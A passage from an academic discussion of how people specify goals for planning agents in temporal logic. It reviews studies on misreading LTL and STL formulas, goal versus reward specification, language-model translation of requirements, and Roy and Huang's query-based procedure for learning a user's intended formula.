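Some of these assumptions are about the world, and more information could confirm or refute them. One example is whether an action can fail forever. Pistore and Vardi call such a run of failures unfair and say that failing to reach the goal in that case is usually acceptable. If endless failure is impossible, a₅ is as sure to reach p from s₂ as a₂ is, so there is no reason to prefer π₁ to π₃ unless the agent is short of time. There is still reason to prefer π₁ to π₂, because a₄ can end in s₅.

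Users often know of a deadline but don't mention it. Someone who asks an assistant to try its best to get a parcel into today's post has given a deadline without stating a number of steps. Someone who asks it to try its best to get through to a busy telephone line probably wants it to keep redialling. Both requests use the phrase "try its best", but a₄ suits the first and a₃ suits the second.

Other differences would remain even if the user knew every probability. Suppose one agent's policy reaches p by noon with probability 0.9, and another's reaches it by evening with probability 0.99. No fact about the domain determines which agent is trying harder. The user has to say how much a delay matters, and may not have thought about it before. The user also has to decide whether to assess the agent's effort or the result, which determines whether an agent in s₅ has satisfied the goal, as the three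 conditionals imply, or failed it, as G implies.

For a single task, asking the user a few questions may be enough to choose a reading. A designer who wants one formula for every domain has a harder job, because the formula has to work with each domain's deadlines and risks. Baral and Zhao's domains can represent a deadline if their states include a clock, but they cannot represent the difference between a 1% chance and a 99% chance.

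## Whether people's judgments can settle what satisfies a goal

The two-domain test requires someone to judge which policies satisfy a goal, and Baral and Zhao make those judgments themselves. If other people judged differently, it would be unclear whose goal the proof was about.

Suppose a delivery robot's instruction is "make a delivery after each pickup", and the robot collects a second parcel before delivering the first. One person says that this breaks the rule and another says that it doesn't. There are three possible reasons:

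- **A misread formula.** The rule exists as a formula, and one of them has misunderstood it.
- **An ambiguous sentence.** The instruction could require a delivery between any two pickups, or only some delivery later on.
- **An unsettled wish.** The user has never considered whether the robot may carry two parcels, so there is no answer yet.

Training can correct a misreading, and clearer wording can remove an ambiguity, but if the user hasn't settled what they want, they still have to decide.

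### Reading and writing temporal formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people understand LTL. They developed their questions with 90 students on an applied logic course, then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. The participants translated sentences into formulas and formulas into sentences, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Many of the questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

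| Task | 57 students: errors | 29 researchers: errors | 11 students reasoning aloud: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to sentence | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging a sequence | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row comes from their counts of answers that showed a misconception, so the full error rates may be higher.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out □. For example, "whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state" is written as □(red → ◯¬red). Without the □, the formula restricts only the first two states.

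Some mistakes also caught researchers. One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was

◇(red ∧ ◯□¬red)

This allows the light to flash several times, because the last flash is enough to satisfy the ◇ condition. The formula ¬red U (red ∧ ◯□¬red) rules out earlier flashes. Four of the researchers' answers had this kind of mistake.

About half of the 57 students thought that "red until blue" could be true even if the blue light never came on. LTL's until operator, U, requires blue to come on eventually. But their reading is normal English, since "leave the light on until a guest arrives" doesn't promise that a guest will come. These students misread the formula, but they may well have agreed with one another about the word "until".

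Some answers marked wrong were reasonable readings of the question. For the phrase "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected ◇blue, but some students wrote ¬blue ∧ ◇blue, because a light can only turn on if it is off. The researchers who coded the answers labelled 18 of the 57 students' 285 formulas as reasonable variants of this sort. After rewording some questions, they found only one among 58 formulas written by other researchers. Correct answers can also hide a misconception. If someone writes the correct formula (x U y) ∧ ◇y, the unnecessary ◇y suggests that they don't know U already guarantees y.

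### Checking everything a formula allows

Judging one sequence is easier than judging a whole specification, which may allow many sequences. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested the harder task with 62 adults, most of whom had little or no experience of formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the operators of LTL. Each participant saw 30 cases from capture the flag, each with a map and a specification for one team's routes. Participants had to say whether every route that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no route could meet it.

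The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted route won, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped once they found it.

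Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation, because presenting some specifications as indented English text or as a decision tree made no detectable difference to accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to help people by making them construct examples. They gave 55 adults ten cases from a similar game and asked them to answer "valid" or "invalid" for each. One group only answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes to support their answer. For "valid", they drew three winning routes that met the specification, and for "invalid", one losing route. In one of these two groups, the program also rejected routes that broke the specification.

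Accuracy was 62% for the group that only answered, 66% for the group that drew routes without feedback, and 67% for the group that drew routes with feedback. These differences were not statistically significant. Of the routes drawn without feedback, 34% broke the specification, which suggests that many participants had misread it. But when a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn permitted routes than people who answered correctly. They had understood their own examples but reached the wrong conclusion about the other permitted routes. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to lose.

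### Describing a behaviour by its goal or its rewards

Rani and colleagues showed fifteen participants videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car. They asked them to specify each behaviour twice, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a reward function (scores for taking an action while a fact is true). Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions.

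The most common mistake participants made with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot put the suitcase down before the end. Their lists would have made more sense if each fact had ◇ in front of it. Participants seem to have understood the behaviour but not what a list of goal facts means.

Two small follow-ups support this explanation. When the videos highlighted facts that became false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a simpler version of the suitcase task, where scores depended only on facts, 15 people got 67% right with each method. Marking was also more lenient for rewards, because a reward could count as correct even if it made other behaviours equally good, as happened with 9% of the rewards in the main study.

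Another 15 people saw a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with reward functions. Recognising the matching behaviour was much easier than writing the specification, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

### When a language model writes the formula

If a language model translates the user's sentence, the user doesn't have to write a formula, but somebody still has to decide whether the translation is right.

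One standard is a reference formula that an expert wrote in advance. A program can check whether the new formula is logically equivalent to it, as Greenman and colleagues did with many of their students' answers. This works for an exam or a benchmark, but a user with a new request has no reference formula.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also looks at how consistently language models produce the same formula. Consistency is useful, but a model could mistranslate a sentence the same way every time. To help non-experts check the result, the study has models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. English text was no more effective than formulas in the capture-the-flag results, which is a reason to test such aids on users.

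Another standard is whether code passes tests. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as HumanEval judge generated code this way, and argues for asking whether specifications capture the user's intent. Tests can help answer that question, but each test pairs an example with a verdict, and someone who knows what the user wants has to supply the verdict.

The original sentence may not help either. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that if a specification omits part of what the user wants, the sentence probably omits it too, because a good translation would otherwise have included it. When both omit it, no program can find the omission by comparing them.

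The remaining option is to show the user example behaviours. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes generating several formulas for an ambiguous sentence, each with a plausibility score, and letting the user compare the behaviours they produce. For example, "go to the mail room or the office and then the exit" could allow the robot to stop at the mail room or require it to finish at the exit in either case. A user shown a route that ends at the mail room can accept or reject it without reading a formula.

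Examples can also help people who write their own formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates behaviours to illustrate a formula, so that the writer can spot where the formula differs from what they meant and revise it. The researchers found the tool useful even though they are trained in logic, but this is their impression, not an experimental result.

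### Choosing a formula one verdict at a time

Asking the user about examples is a practical form of the two-domain test. In both, a person judges a behaviour without looking at a formula, and the verdict rules out every formula that gives the opposite answer. Baral and Zhao choose two cases for which every formula in the language gives the same answer, so a person who accepts one case and rejects the other rules out the whole language. A program that helps a user choose between two formulas instead searches for one case on which the two formulas differ, and the user's verdict eliminates one of them.

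Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this into a complete procedure for a version of LTL that describes finite runs. In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between, but can't write the formula:

□(pickup → ◯(¬pickup U deliver))

The procedure works as follows:

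1. The user judges a few runs. Here the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects a run in which both happen at the same step.
2. The program asks whether something required is missing. The user says that the robot should deliver the object after a pickup. The program records this as the hint □(pickup → ◇deliver) and first searches formulas that fit it.
3. The program lists the formulas, up to a size limit, that agree with all the verdicts so far. It takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
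4. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a run that satisfies only one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking the user anything.
5. If there is such a run, the user judges it. The program deletes every formula that disagrees with the verdict. If this includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

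At one stage, the hypothesis is □(pickup → ◇◯deliver), which requires a delivery at some step after each pickup, and the rival is the formula the user wants. The program finds the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies the hypothesis but violates the rival. The user rejects the run, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The program needs 16 verdicts in total, or 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang tested the procedure on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all rivals, it always found the target. After ten initial verdicts, it needed an average of 6.2 more verdicts if runs could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 more if the runs had to be possible in a particular environment, such as a simulated taxi service.

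However, the user in these experiments was another program that already had the target formula, so it never made a mistake. A person might make one, and a single wrong verdict permanently deletes the target from the list. If someone judged each run correctly with probability 0.95, the chance of judging all 16 correctly would be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Roy and Huang also assume that the program receives a correct translation of the user's hint. They suggest that a language model could provide it, but don't test this.

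### Which disagreements the studies can detect

Each experiment fixes the right answer in advance, which limits the kinds of disagreement it can detect.

| Study | What is fixed in advance | Misread formula | Ambiguous sentence | Unsettled wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues | a correct answer to each question | yes | sometimes, if a coder recognises another reading | no |
| Siu and colleagues | the aim of winning | yes, but mixed with failures to consider every route | no | no |
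| Hurley and colleagues | the aim of winning | yes, partly from the routes people draw | no | no |
| Rani and colleagues | the behaviour or the specification | yes | no | no |
| Roy and Huang | the target formula | no, because the user doesn't read formulas | no | no |

Methods that offer several translations can reveal that a sentence is ambiguous if the language model detects more than one reading. An interactive system such as *ClarifySTL* (2026), which clarifies requirements while translating them into STL, could also prompt a user to choose a reading.

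An unsettled wish is harder to detect because people can judge a case even if they had no view on it beforehand. In the robot example, the user's hint doesn't mention two pickups in a row. A real user might never have thought about this case, but the program would still ask for a yes or no, and would give an improvised answer the same weight as a settled one. Users can answer "unsure" to the program's general questions, but not when they judge a run.

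Researchers could look for unsettled wishes by describing the same case to the same people twice, some weeks apart, and letting them answer "undecided". If people understood the case both times but gave different verdicts, they probably had no settled wish or had changed their minds. None of these studies does this. They also don't test which behaviours people think satisfy an ordinary request such as "try your best", so they provide only indirect evidence about the judgments that Baral and Zhao need.

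### How much agreement can settle

A good argument for relying on people's judgments is that the two-domain test needs verdicts on only two concrete cases, described in words. The studies suggest that people handle concrete cases better than formulas. A majority vote among several judges can also correct individual mistakes. If each judge were right with probability 0.88 and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right about 98.6% of the time.

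Judges' mistakes are not always independent, as the students' shared misreading of "until" shows. Taking a vote doesn't help much when half the judges have the same misconception. But the students misread a formula, and the judges in a two-domain test don't need to see one.

The proof applies to anyone who gives the two verdicts, even if nobody else shares them. Agreement matters because it shows that the goal is common enough for the result to be interesting. A clear majority is sufficient for this.

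Agreement about some examples can't show that a formula expresses a goal, because it doesn't settle the other cases. Judges who all agreed about the two doors could still split evenly on π₁ in the five-state domain, where Baral and Zhao's two formulas for "try your best" give different results.

Roy and Huang's program can get from 16 verdicts to a single formula only if the user's wish matches some formula on its list. Many other requirements fit the same 16 verdicts but are not on the list. In the experiments the list always included a match, because the researchers set the limit on formula size to one more than the size of the target.

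The program's comparisons also don't reveal when the assumption is false. The program asks only about runs on which two remaining formulas give different verdicts, so one of them will fit whatever the user answers. For example, LTL cannot express the goal that p holds at every even step. If the user has this goal, the program will finish with a formula that fits all the user's verdicts but is wrong about some other run, unless the initial verdicts rule out every formula on the list. The program also wouldn't ask about both cases in a two-domain test, because once the user has judged one, all the remaining formulas give the same verdict on the other.

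Roy and Huang include a final check that can catch such errors, in which the user judges new runs chosen at random. If the formula is wrong about more than 1% of such runs, the chance of finding no error in 300 of them is below 5%. But judging 300 runs is a lot to ask of a person, and the check could still miss an error that affects only rare situations.

For the two doors, the user would also need to see more than a run, because "shut, shut, open" doesn't show whether the robot had a key and ignored it.
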